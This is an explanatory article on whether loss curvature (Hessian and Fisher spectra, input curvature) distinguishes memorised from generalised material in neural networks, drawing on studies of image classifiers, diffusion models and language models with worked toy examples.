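# Loss curvature as a sign of memorisation or generalisation in neural networks

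## What do loss curvature and memorisation mean?

Loss curvature describes how steeply a trained neural network's error rises when its weights, the numbers set by training, change slightly from their trained values. The error rises steeply when the weights change in some directions and barely at all in others. Researchers have asked whether this pattern can distinguish what a network has memorised from what it has learned in a way that works on new inputs. The question matters in practice because networks memorise a lot. According to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, the language model Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly the whole first Harry Potter novel from the first few words of its opening chapter heading. If memorised text were stored in a recognisable part of the weights, researchers could look for it, and perhaps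 remove it, without knowing the text in advance.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and simple non-linear steps. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on given data. Classifiers and language models mostly use the log-loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right label or the actual next word. A probability of 1 on the right answer gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69.

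The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and training uses it to move downhill. At the bottom of a valley all the slopes are zero, so the gradient is the same whether the valley is narrow or wide. Telling the two apart requires second derivatives, which make up a matrix called the Hessian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes.

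A network with only two weights, a and b, might have the loss L = 50a² + 0.5b². The gradient is (100a, b), which is zero at the minimum, a = b = 0. The Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From the minimum, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along a, the sharp direction, but by only 0.005 along b, the flat direction.

Real Hessians are rarely this simple, because weights interact. Suppose that L = 25.25a² + 49.5ab + 25.25b². Neither weight is sharp or flat by itself. Moving a and b by equal amounts in the same direction raises the loss steeply, while moving them by equal amounts in opposite directions barely raises it. This is the same valley as before, turned by 45 degrees. The Hessian's eigenvectors and eigenvalues describe the valley whichever way it is turned. An eigenvector is a direction v that the Hessian H only rescales, so that Hv = λv, and the eigenvalue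 λ is the curvature along it. Both valleys have eigenvalues 100 and 1. At a minimum, a step of length s along an eigenvector raises the loss by about ½λs². A negative eigenvalue marks a direction in which the loss curves downwards. The curvature spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest, with their directions. Some studies summarise it with one number, either the top eigenvalue or the sum of them all.

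### The Fisher matrix as a stand-in

A network with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The Hessian also usually has some negative eigenvalues, since training tends to stop short of a true minimum. Many of the memorisation studies therefore use a related matrix, the Fisher information matrix. It is just as large, but some approximations to it take little compute. The most important of these for large networks is K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature).

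*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute the Fisher information matrix for classifiers. For each input and possible output, let s be the gradient of the log-probability that the network assigns to that output. The matrix ssᵀ contains the products of all pairs of entries of s. The Fisher matrix is the sum of ssᵀ over all outputs, weighted by the probability the network gives each output, then averaged over the inputs. The curvature along a direction v is therefore an average of (s·v)², which cannot be negative. It measures how fast the network's predictions change as the weights move, and it does not depend on the correct labels.

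The Fisher is close to the Hessian when the network's errors are small, even though only the Hessian depends on the labels. The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts. The first, the Gauss-Newton matrix, converts the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs into curvature in the weights. The second multiplies the curvature of the outputs, as a function of the weights, by the size of the network's errors. For log-loss with the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the Gauss-Newton part equals the Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the difference between the Fisher and the Hessian by the size of the errors, so it vanishes at a perfect fit.

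An example with one weight, where the Hessian and the Fisher are single numbers, shows how they converge as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. Suppose the network's score for that answer is w², which gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w²)). At w = 0 the probability is 0.5, the Hessian is −1 and the Fisher is 0. At w = 1 the probability is 0.73, the Hessian is 0.25 and the Fisher is 0.79. At w = 2 the probability is 0.98, the Hessian is 0.25 and the Fisher is 0.28.

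*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), the Goodfire paper behind much of the recent interest, writes the Fisher as equal to the Hessian averaged over labelled data. The two are exactly equal only when the labels come from the network's own predictions; with real training labels, the error term remains. Kunstner and colleagues warn that the "empirical Fisher", which uses the training labels in place of the network's own outputs, does not in general measure curvature. In a least-squares fit that passes through every data point, each point's gradient is zero, so the empirical Fisher is also zero, however sharp the minimum.

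### What the spectrum of a trained network looks like

The Hessian's eigenvalue spectrum is very lopsided. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) measured VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, on several datasets and found a huge concentration of eigenvalues at zero and a handful of large outliers, about as many as there were classes. In *Hessian Surgery* (2026), the spectrum of a ten-class network has eight clear outliers, from 828.6 down to 20.5, while the median eigenvalue in the bulk is 0.0134. If the ½λs² rule held that far out, a step of 0.1 would add about 4 to the loss along the sharpest direction and less than 0.0001 along a typical bulk direction.

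Language models are harder to measure. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) found isolated outlier eigenvalues in Pythia-160M, a small open model, but only within a certain range of a numerical step size. Outside that range, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. They also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model of about 120 billion weights on Wikipedia text and found large negative eigenvalues. They interpret this as a sign that the model had not memorised the text, since the loss on it could still fall in some directions. They call their plot of the spectrum only indicative because they do not know what OpenAI trained the model on. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so a study based on it could not have detected this.

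When Papyan split the Hessian into its two parts, the outlier eigenvalues came from the Gauss-Newton part, but most of the bulk on the training data came from the part that the Fisher leaves out. So the Fisher is a good guide to which directions are sharp, but it may well rank the flat ones differently from the Hessian. This matters because some researchers look for memorisation in the flat directions.

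One reason the bulk exists is that networks have redundant weights. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) studies linear networks, which compute a single matrix from inputs to outputs however many layers they have. A linear network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights (leaving out biases), but the matrix it computes has only 7,840 entries, so at least nine-tenths of the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix must be zero. Another reason, which Papyan gives for VGG11, is that the training set is small compared with the number of weights.

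Neither reason seems to be a full explanation. Arjevani (2026) points out in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that the bulk persists when examples far outnumber weights, and even for the loss averaged over the entire data distribution instead of a sample. Arjevani's explanation is based on symmetry. The trained network is close to a more symmetric configuration in which many eigenvalues are equal, including a large group at zero. The network's small departure from that symmetry splits the equal eigenvalues into the clusters that people observe. In a problem with k classes, an eigenvalue that occurs k − 1 times splits into k − 1 outliers.

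Flat directions remain even when the loss is averaged over the entire distribution, which leaves no particular training set to memorise. A near-zero eigenvalue is therefore not evidence of a stored memory, and many flat directions may hold nothing. Researchers can sensibly ask whether memorised material, where a network has some, lies among the flat directions more than other material does.

### Kinds of memorisation

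A network memorises a training example when it fits the example in a way that does not carry over to others. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses a formal definition from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, which involves training many networks on random subsets of the data. An example's memorisation score is the average accuracy on it among networks that saw it in training, minus the average among those that did not. If the networks that saw a photograph label it correctly 95% of the time and the others 10%, the score is 0.85. Training a large language model hundreds of times is impractical, so most curvature experiments either plant material that a network can only memorise or test whether the network recites its training data.

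The classic way to make a network memorise known examples is to give them random labels. Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a wrong label chosen at random. No rule predicts these labels, so a network that reproduces them has memorised them. Each image also has a true label, so researchers can check whether the network predicts it once the memorisation is removed.

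In a separate experiment, Bernstein and colleagues added 500 images of pure noise, 1% of the training set, and gave each a random class as its label. These images have no true class that the network could predict instead.

Studies of language models usually test for memorisation by giving the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. This is narrower than testing whether the model knows a fact. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contains it. Verbatim output is also imperfect evidence of memorisation, since *Reason to Rote* (2025) cites work in which models produced passages verbatim that had not been in their training data.

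In the least familiar kind of memorisation, a network memorises a fixed set of tasks. Bernstein and colleagues trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on sequences of number pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden rule, y = w·x. The network should work out w from the earlier pairs and use it to predict the last y. The training sequences use a limited set of rules, and when that set is small, the network first learns to infer new rules and later overfits to the ones in the set. Because it never sees any w directly, it is memorising concepts rather than inputs.

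The same network can show both memorisation and generalisation, which is correct performance on data outside the training set. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with 10% random labels, and it still classified 68.7% of unseen validation images correctly, compared with 77.2% for the same design trained on clean labels.

### Why "reasoning" is harder to pin down

Generalisation is easy to measure by testing a network on data held back from training. "Reasoning" describes how the network reached its answer, which a test score does not show. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found it unclear what researchers meant by the word. One survey gave several definitions, ranging from systematic logical thought to "informal" reasoning by intuition and experience.

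*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning more strictly, as a search through intermediate steps in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. Between reasoning and memorisation it places "comprehension", which is learned association that survives rewording. A right answer can come from any of the three. By these definitions, even grokking, a late jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data, counts as comprehension, so a network could generalise perfectly without reasoning.

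The curvature studies do not settle this, and were not really meant to. Merullo and colleagues use "logical reasoning" to name a group of benchmarks, so their report that reasoning survives a change to the weights means that scores on those benchmarks held up.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that curvature reveals memorisation may have any of these in mind:

1. Around a memorised example, the loss on that one example is more sharply curved than the loss on an example that the network handles by a general rule. (Some studies measure this by moving the weights, others by moving the input.)
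2. When one averages the loss over many examples, the weight directions that serve memorised data have low curvature, and those that serve many inputs at once have higher curvature.
3. Of two trained networks that fit their training data equally well, the one at the flatter minimum generalises better, an idea known as the flat-minimum hypothesis.

Claim 1, that memorisation is sharp, and claim 2, that it is flat, are compatible because they concern different matrices. Claim 1 is about the Hessian of one example's loss, and claim 2 is about the average of thousands of such Hessians. Merullo and colleagues nevertheless present their result as an inversion of the earlier view. Claim 3 compares one network with another, usually by a single number such as the top eigenvalue, so it could be true or false regardless of what individual directions within either network do.

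## Is the loss sharper around memorised examples?

In image classifiers, the loss is usually sharper around memorised examples when sharpness is measured by changing the image while keeping the weights fixed. The loss on a labelled image depends on its pixel values as well as the weights, so it also has a Hessian with respect to the pixels. Most of the evidence that memorised examples are sharp comes from this input Hessian.

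A mislabelled photograph shows why the loss might be sharper around memorised examples. Suppose a network has memorised a picture of a cat labelled "truck". It gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 on the picture itself, but only 0.1 on two slightly altered versions, each a distance d away in opposite directions. The loss for the label "truck" is then about 0.1 at the picture and 2.3 at both neighbours. Any smooth curve through those three values has a second derivative of about 4.4/d² somewhere between the neighbours, so the loss must curve sharply if d is small. If the network had recognised a real truck by a general rule, the loss would be low at all three points and need not curve sharply. However, the sharpest curvature may not be exactly at the memorised picture, which complicates the measurement.

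### Measuring curvature around one image

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, turned this idea into a score that requires training only one network. The input Hessian H of a single 32 × 32 colour image has about 9.4 million entries, so they estimate the score without computing H in full. They draw a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal chance, add hv to the image for a small number h, and divide the resulting change in the loss gradient by h, which gives approximately Hv. The squared length of Hv, averaged over random v, equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. Squaring stops positive and negative curvature from cancelling, as eigenvalues of 3 and −3 would in a plain sum.

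The score for an image x is

Curv(x) = (1/nT) Σₜ Σᵢ ‖∇ₓLₜ(x + hvᵢ) − ∇ₓLₜ(x)‖²

where Lₜ is the loss under the weights at epoch t (an epoch is one pass through the training data), T is the number of epochs and n is the number of random vectors, typically 10. The formula leaves out the factor 1/h² because only comparisons between images matter.

Averaging over epochs is essential because curvature changes during training. On CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, the average curvature around training images rose until the network began to overfit, at about epoch 20, and then fell. Garg and colleagues attribute the fall to the log-loss, which keeps pushing the network towards certainty after it has the right answer. In a two-class network whose score changes at rate g along some direction in the image, the curvature in that direction is p(1 − p)g², where p is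 the probability of the assigned label. That is 0.25g² at p = 0.5 and only about 0.01g² at p = 0.99. The loss around a memorised image can therefore be flat by the end of training, even though it rises steeply further away. Around validation images, which the network never trained on, curvature rose throughout training. *Curvature Clues*, a follow-up paper, uses the difference in curvature between training and unseen images to guess whether an image was in the training set.

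### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

Garg and colleagues checked the score against an independent measure of memorisation, the leave-one-out scores that Feldman and Zhang (2020) had calculated from thousands of training runs for *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. These are memorisation scores of the kind defined earlier, which compare networks that trained on an example with networks that did not.

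A correctly labelled but unusual example, such as an odd-looking handbag, can score as high as a mislabelled one. Feldman and Zhang tested a theory that natural images have a long tail of rare, atypical examples, and that a network has to memorise these to come close to the best possible accuracy on new data.

The curvature scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the Feldman–Zhang scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Among the 5,000 most memorised CIFAR-100 images, it was 0.90. Two lists of non-negative numbers have a positive cosine similarity even if they are unrelated, so 0.82 is weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.82 would be. Comparisons with other measures are more informative. The same curvature estimate reached 0.18 when taken only at the end of training, and three other proxies that take little compute, such as how early the network learns an image, reached between 0.51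 and 0.61.

In another test, Garg and colleagues randomly mislabelled 1% to 10% of the images and ranked all the images by curvature. They measured success by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. The AUROC was at least 99.9% on MNIST's handwritten digits. As the share of wrong labels grew, it fell from 97.4% to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.9% to 84.3% on CIFAR-100. Another method, based on how soon a network forgets an image once training continues without it, did better on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC fell from 94.8% to 91.0%. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

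When the researchers trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, 45 of the 100 highest-curvature ImageNet images belonged to pairs of the same picture with different labels, such as "folding chair" and "rocking chair". They then added 250 duplicates to CIFAR-100, and these made up 80 of the 100 highest-curvature images. Extending the list to 500 images raised the count only to 139. The forgetting method found only one of the added duplicates.

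These pairs may not be memorised. If two copies are identical pixel for pixel, a network must give them the same output, so the best it can do is split the probability between the two labels. At p = 0.5 the factor p(1 − p) does not shrink during training, so the high curvature may come from the conflicting labels. Some high scores have even less to do with memorisation. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, dark, low-contrast clothes tended to have high curvature.

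### A bound linking curvature, memorisation and privacy

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, looked for a theoretical reason for the agreement. They proved that, with high probability,

|mem(i)| ≤ (1/L) · E[Curv(i)] + c₁

where mem(i) is the leave-one-out score of example i, L is the largest possible loss, and E[Curv(i)] is the expected input curvature at i of networks trained without i. The offset c₁ is the same for every example, so the limit on memorisation rises in a straight line with curvature.

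The proof assumes that:

- leaving out one example changes the expected loss by at most β;
- the average training loss is within γ of the expected loss on new data;
- the model's expected loss is within Δ of the best achievable;
- the input Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance;
- the training set contains pairs of nearby examples, separated by a small random displacement α.

With m training examples, the offset is

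c₁ = [ρE‖α‖³/6 + mβ + (4m − 1)γ + 2(m − 1)Δ] / L

The bound provides almost no numerical guarantee. A memorisation score cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules something out only if c₁ is below 1. With 50,000 training images, the γ term alone pushes c₁ above that limit unless γ/L is under about 0.000005. The CIFAR-100 network of Garg and colleagues classified 99.99% of its training images and 75.09% of its test images correctly, and a gap of that order is thousands of times too large. Even a tight bound would show only that low curvature implies little memorisation, leaving open whether sharp examples are memorised.

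The evidence for a linear relationship therefore comes from the experiments. Ravikumar and colleagues measured curvature in 1,000 CIFAR-100 networks and 100 ImageNet networks that Feldman and Zhang had released. They sorted the images into 50 bins by memorisation score and plotted the highest curvature in each bin. The points lay close to a line, though less so at the extremes, especially on ImageNet. The fit improved when they let L vary with the number of images in a bin. A plot of bin maxima shows little about how well curvature ranks individual images. Also, the theorem is about the trace of the Hessian, while the measurements, like those of Garg and colleagues, estimate the sum of its squared eigenvalues.

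They took these measurements at the end of training, when Garg and colleagues had found a single network's curvature nearly useless. One possible reason for the better result is that each released network had trained on only 70% of the images. The average for an image therefore includes many networks that never trained on it, and the theorem is about those networks. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) has results consistent with this explanation for image generators. It found that curvature at a training image does not reflect how many copies the training set held, but proved that the effect of removing an image depends, to leading order, on the curvature of the model trained without it.

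Differential privacy guarantees that removing any one training example changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Ravikumar and colleagues proved that, under this guarantee, memorisation scores cannot exceed 1 − e^(−ε), which is 0.095 for ε = 0.1 and 0.63 for ε = 1. In 240 networks trained with differential privacy, the scores of the 500 most memorised CIFAR-100 images rose with ε and stayed well below this limit.

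They also proved that average input curvature is at most L(m + 1)(1 − e^(−ε)) plus another offset, and reported a close fit to networks trained with ε between 5 and 100. Over that range, however, 1 − e^(−ε) rises only from 0.993 to 1, so the experiment hardly tests this privacy term. Nearly all of the fitted curve's shape must come from L, which they modelled separately from the networks' measured losses.

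### Sharpness in image generators

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, often guided by a text prompt. Each time, the network in effect estimates the gradient of log p(x), the direction in which the image x becomes more probable. Curvature in this research means the second derivative of −log p(x) with respect to the image, or to the compressed version of it that systems such as Stable Diffusion work on, with the weights again held fixed.

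High curvature at a pixel means that its value can vary only a little. If the pixels vary independently and follow a bell curve, the curvature at each one is 1 divided by its variance, so a variance of 0.01 gives a curvature of 100. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a version of this relation that holds partway through generation. If the curvature at a pixel is c, the noise level is σ and the original image has been scaled by α, the pixel's remaining variance is (σ²/α²)(1 − σ²c), which reaches zero when c = 1/σ².

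An image generator that has memorised part of a picture will keep those pixels the same across samples. It can also do this without memorisation, as when the prompt asks for a black background. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) provides the framework for separating overfitting from constraints in the data themselves. Kim and Lee isolate the overfitting by subtracting a baseline from the curvature at each pixel. The baseline comes from either the same model without the prompt or a less-trained version of the model.

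They tested the resulting maps on Stable Diffusion, using the regions that stay the same across near-duplicate training images as the ground truth. Overlap in the table is the area that the map and the true region share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

| Map, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Overlap, partly copied images | Overlap, all images | Memorised prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
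|---|---|---|---|
| Raw curvature | 0.586 | 0.522 | 8.2% |
| Curvature minus no-prompt baseline | 0.899 | 0.953 | 98.2% |
| Curvature minus less-trained baseline | 0.921 | 0.867 | 90.0% |
| Squared gradient difference, prompt versus no prompt | 0.830 | 0.918 | 98.2% |
| Earlier attention-based method | 0.751 | 0.564 | 39.0% |

Raw curvature barely improves on marking every pixel as copied, which scores 0.560 on the partly copied images and 0.522 on the full set. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the subtraction. Kim and Lee chose the best threshold for each map on the test images, so the overlaps are best cases. For merely detecting a memorised prompt, the gradient difference, which they derive as an approximation to the curvature difference, works as well as curvature and takes less compute. Their method detects pixels that do not vary, so it misses looser kinds of memorisation, such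 as a celebrity's likeness or an artist's style.

*TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) tracked the curvature through the sampling process. In 200 samples, the strongest curvature in memorised images rose sharply near the end and stayed in the same places between steps. The method averages the maps from the last two of 50 steps and smooths the result along the image's contours. On partly copied images, it achieved an overlap of 0.942, compared with 0.922 for the best version of Kim and Lee's method in the same comparison. The last step alone gave 0.936, so following the trajectory accounts for only 0.006 of the 0.020 gain.

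Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, offers an account of where the sharpness comes from. The thesis treats −log p(x) as an energy, so probable images have low energy, and uses a toy model whose training points lie on a circle of radius 1. Trained on two points, the model has a separate energy minimum at each. With nine points, new minima start to appear where there was no training point. With 1,000, the low-energy region is a continuous ring. In the limit of infinite data and little noise, the energy at distance R from the centre is (R − 1)², so the curvature is 2 across the ring and 0 along it. Even a model that has generalised perfectly is therefore sharp in directions that lead away from the data, so a baseline is needed.

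The same progression appeared when Pham trained generators on four image datasets, at 38 training-set sizes each. Curvature at the training images fell as the training set grew. Generated images that copied a training image generally had fewer flat directions around them than novel ones, although not at every training-set size. Sharpness is harder to interpret as memorisation because an intermediate group of images also tends to lie in sharp pits. These images, such as a shirt with one sleeve, match nothing in the training data, but the generator produces them repeatedly.

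A check on Stable Diffusion found the same ordering, but it used only a few handpicked examples. All of its samples had fairly sharp surroundings. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025), the paper behind that part of the thesis, attributes this to the text prompt narrowing the range of possible images.

### Large curvature or concentrated curvature?

The loss was sharp around the cat photograph because its label differed from those of its neighbours, but labels that follow a rule can also change quickly from one input to the next. *On the Geometry of Memorization* (Bathula, 2026) studies this in a network's representations, the internal activations it computes from an input. Their second-order variation measures how unevenly they change as the input moves. Bathula shows that fitting rapidly varying labels forces this variation to be large, and finds in experiments that it is large for both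 structured and random labels. With structured labels, the variation is smooth and spread across the whole space, while with random labels it occurs in sparse, high spikes.

In one dimension, a smooth curve through points at spacing d that alternate between 0 and 1 must have a second derivative of size 2/d² somewhere between any three consecutive points. A single stray 1 in a long row of 0s forces the same value, but only around that point. The size of the curvature at one example is therefore not enough to distinguish a random label from a rule with fine detail without also looking at nearby points.

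### From inputs to weights

Nearly all of these measurements hold the weights fixed, so they do not directly show which weights store a memorised example. But curvature in the input is related to curvature in the weights. For example, a network's first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If G is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the input Hessian is WᵀGW, and the trace of the Hessian for the layer's weights is ‖x‖² times the trace of G. A memorised example with an unusually large G will therefore tend to have a sharp loss with respect to both the input and the first layer's weights.

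Rescaling the inputs and weights can change input curvature and weight curvature in opposite directions. Halving every pixel value and doubling the first layer's weight matrix W leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it makes the input curvature four times as large and cuts that layer's weight curvature to a quarter. Even measuring weight curvature directly on one example would not show which weight directions are sharp in the averaged loss, because that depends on how many examples are sensitive to each direction.

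## Why do memorised examples lie in flat directions once curvature is averaged?

A weight direction that matters to only one example looks flat when curvature is averaged over a large dataset, even if it is sharp for that example. According to Merullo and colleagues, each memorised example is sharp in its own direction, while the directions behind general abilities have moderate curvature across many examples.

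### The averaging argument

The Fisher matrix of a dataset is the average of one matrix per example, F = (1/n) Σ Fₓ, where Fₓ measures how sensitive the network's output on example x is to each change in the weights. The curvature along a direction v of length 1 is therefore

vᵀFv = (1/n) Σ vᵀFₓv

which is the average of the n examples' own curvatures along v.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, and one direction in weight space supports a skill that every example needs. The loss has curvature 1 in this direction for each example, so the average is also 1. A second direction, at right angles to the first, is used only to recite one memorised passage. Its curvature is 100 for that passage and 0 for every other example, so its average is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The second direction is therefore 100 times as curved as the first for the memorised passage, but only a tenth as curved when averaged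 over the dataset.

The private direction does not have to be unusually sharp for averaging to make it flat. If its curvature for the one passage were 1, its average would be 0.001, which is flatter still. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the evidence that single memorised examples are sharp, most of which comes from changing the input and not the weights. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this difference in a footnote and say that it is not important for their point. They are right about the claim about averages, but that claim does require that few other examples are sensitive to the private direction.

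Earlier work on image classifiers supports the claim that shared directions stay sharp. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) traced the Hessian's outlier eigenvalues to gradients with a common mean. The part of the Hessian that produces these outliers averages products ggᵀ, where g is a gradient of the network's output scores. If the gradients vary around a nonzero mean, the product of that mean with itself contributes a large eigenvalue, however widely the individual gradients scatter.

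### Dilution, not cancellation

Averaging over many examples dilutes the curvature in directions that are sharp for only one example. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions "largely cancel in the average", which is misleading for the matrices they use. Curvature is never negative in the Fisher matrix or its K-FAC approximation, so one example's curvature cannot offset another's.

An older argument about gradients has much the same form. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) considers two examples whose gradients each consist of a private part and a shared part. The sum of the two gradients contains the shared part twice and each private part once, so training moves the weights further in the direction that helps both examples. Chatterjee proposed that this is why networks generalise when they could memorise instead. Gradients have signs, so they cancel when two examples pull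 the weights in opposite directions. Some cancellation is also possible in the full Hessian, because a single example can have negative curvature.

Averaging can make each private direction look flat while their total curvature remains large. Suppose that each of the 1,000 examples has a private direction with curvature 100. Each direction then has an average curvature of only 0.1, but together they add up to 100, compared with 1 for the shared direction. The private directions used for memorisation therefore account for 99% of the total curvature, even though each one looks flat. A method that kept the sharpest directions until they made up a fixed share of the total would have to keep many private directions too.

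### What the argument predicts about repeated text

If m of the n examples depend on a direction, and each has curvature c along it, the average curvature is mc/n. In the example above, the private direction has the same average curvature as the shared one when the dataset contains 10 copies of the memorised passage, since 10 × 100/1,000 = 1. With more than 10 copies, its average curvature is higher, and anyone looking for memorised text among the flat directions would miss it. This is a prediction from the averaging argument, not an experimental finding.

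The prediction depends on the passage's share of the data, which is 1% here, rather than on the number of copies. With the same curvatures, a dataset of a billion passages would need 10 million copies. Few real texts are likely to recur often enough to outrank a skill that every example needs. A weaker prediction is more plausible. The more often a text recurs, the sharper its directions should be, and the more likely they are to outrank skills that only some inputs need. Two observations by Merullo and colleagues fit this. After they removed low-curvature parts of a language model's weights, the model could still recite the opening of the US Constitution and kept common facts better than rare ones.

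The average also depends on which examples go into it. Merullo and colleagues estimate curvature from about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a small sample of the training text. Most passages that occur only once or twice in training will not be in that sample, so they contribute nothing to the average. Any curvature measured in the directions specific to these passages comes from other text.

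### Do memorised examples have private directions?

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tested something close to this assumption in Pythia, a family of open language models. They chose passages that the finished model could recite, producing the next 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32. At checkpoints across the training run, they measured the cosine between the gradient of each passage's loss and the weight update that a batch of other text would cause. A cosine of zero means that a small update from the other text leaves the loss on the passage unchanged.

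For memorised passages that occurred at most five times in the training data, the cosine stayed near zero on average for most of training. For passages that occurred more often, it turned negative early and kept falling. Other text continually weakened the model's memory of these more frequent passages, which would explain why the model needed to see them repeatedly. It also suggests that much-repeated text shares its directions with other text. If so, the other text adds to the curvature of those directions, which would push repeated text further up the spectrum than the copies alone would.

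The result for rare passages is consistent with private directions but is weak evidence for them. Passages that the model had not memorised also had cosines near zero. An average gradient of zero also does not imply low curvature. If half the other examples have a slope of +1 along some direction and half have a slope of −1, the slopes average to 0, but their squares average to 1.

Bernstein and colleagues took a more direct approach and measured how many examples contribute to each direction's curvature. For the k-th eigenvector of a layer's Fisher matrix, let cᵢ be the curvature along it for example i alone. The participation ratio is

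Ψ = (Σ cᵢ)² / (n Σ cᵢ²)

If m of the n examples contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, Ψ = m/n. In the earlier case with 1,000 examples, Ψ is 1 for the shared direction and 0.001 for the private one. An eigenvalue can be low because few examples depend on the direction or because many depend on it weakly. The ratio helps distinguish these cases, and only the first fits the averaging argument.

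In the first layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of pure noise, the participation ratio fell roughly tenfold from the sharpest directions to the flattest. Photographs dominated the sharp end of the spectrum and the memorised noise images were concentrated at the flat end, as the averaging argument suggests.

A tenfold fall is small, though, compared with the 50,500-fold fall in the ratio between a direction on which all 50,500 training images depend equally and a direction on which only one depends. The network is a ResNet-20, whose first layer has only 432 weights in the standard design, so each noise image could not have its own direction in this layer. More likely, the noise images share directions that set them apart from photographs. In a related test, Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine sharpest directions of a single noise image. Accuracy on the noise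 images as a whole fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on the training photographs did not fall.

Averaging can flatten directions that are curved for a small group of examples, as well as those curved for only one. The 500 noise images are about 1% of the training set, so if a direction has curvature c for each of them and 0 for the photographs, its average curvature is only about 0.01c.

The results for wrong labels fit the argument less well. In the network trained with 10% random labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed to the first layer's curvature in a constant ratio across the spectrum. If memorised examples were sharp mainly in their own directions, the mislabelled images should have contributed a larger share of the curvature at the flat end.

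### How a wrong label can hide in flat directions

A wrong label can be stored in flat directions even when the mislabelled example contributes to curvature just like any other. A toy dataset from *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates this. The model's output is a weighted sum of six features. Each of the four training examples has one feature to itself and shares the sixth with the others. With the signs simplified, the examples are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and so on, and the right answer is always 1. The fifth feature occurs only in a test example, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1).

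Chatterjee and Zielinski used the dataset to show that the average gradient is four times as strong on the shared weight as on any private one. With a loss of half the squared error, the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the training examples, and its eigenvalues are 1.25, then 0.25 three times, then 0 twice. The shared weight makes up 80% of the squared length of the sharpest direction, and each of the four private weights makes up 5%. The three directions with curvature 0.25 raise some private weights and lower others by the same total amount. If the examples had no shared feature, all four non-zero eigenvalues would be 0.25, and the spectrum could not be used to tell the weights apart.

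Now suppose the first example has the wrong answer, −1. Gradient descent starting from zero fits all four answers exactly, with the weights (−1.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0.4). Keeping only the part of these weights along the sharpest direction gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.4), and the output becomes 0.5 on all four training examples. The output on the mislabelled example therefore changes from −1 to 0.5, which has the right sign. The output on the test example stays at 0.4.

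The flat directions therefore stored the wrong label. Yet the mislabelled example contributes exactly as much curvature as each of the other examples, both to the sharp direction and to the three flat directions taken together, because this Hessian does not depend on the labels. Participation ratios measure how strongly the output on an example responds when the weights move along a direction, not what the trained weights have stored there. A wrong label is an exception to a rule that similar examples follow, so the model has to store it in weights that distinguish this example from the rest.

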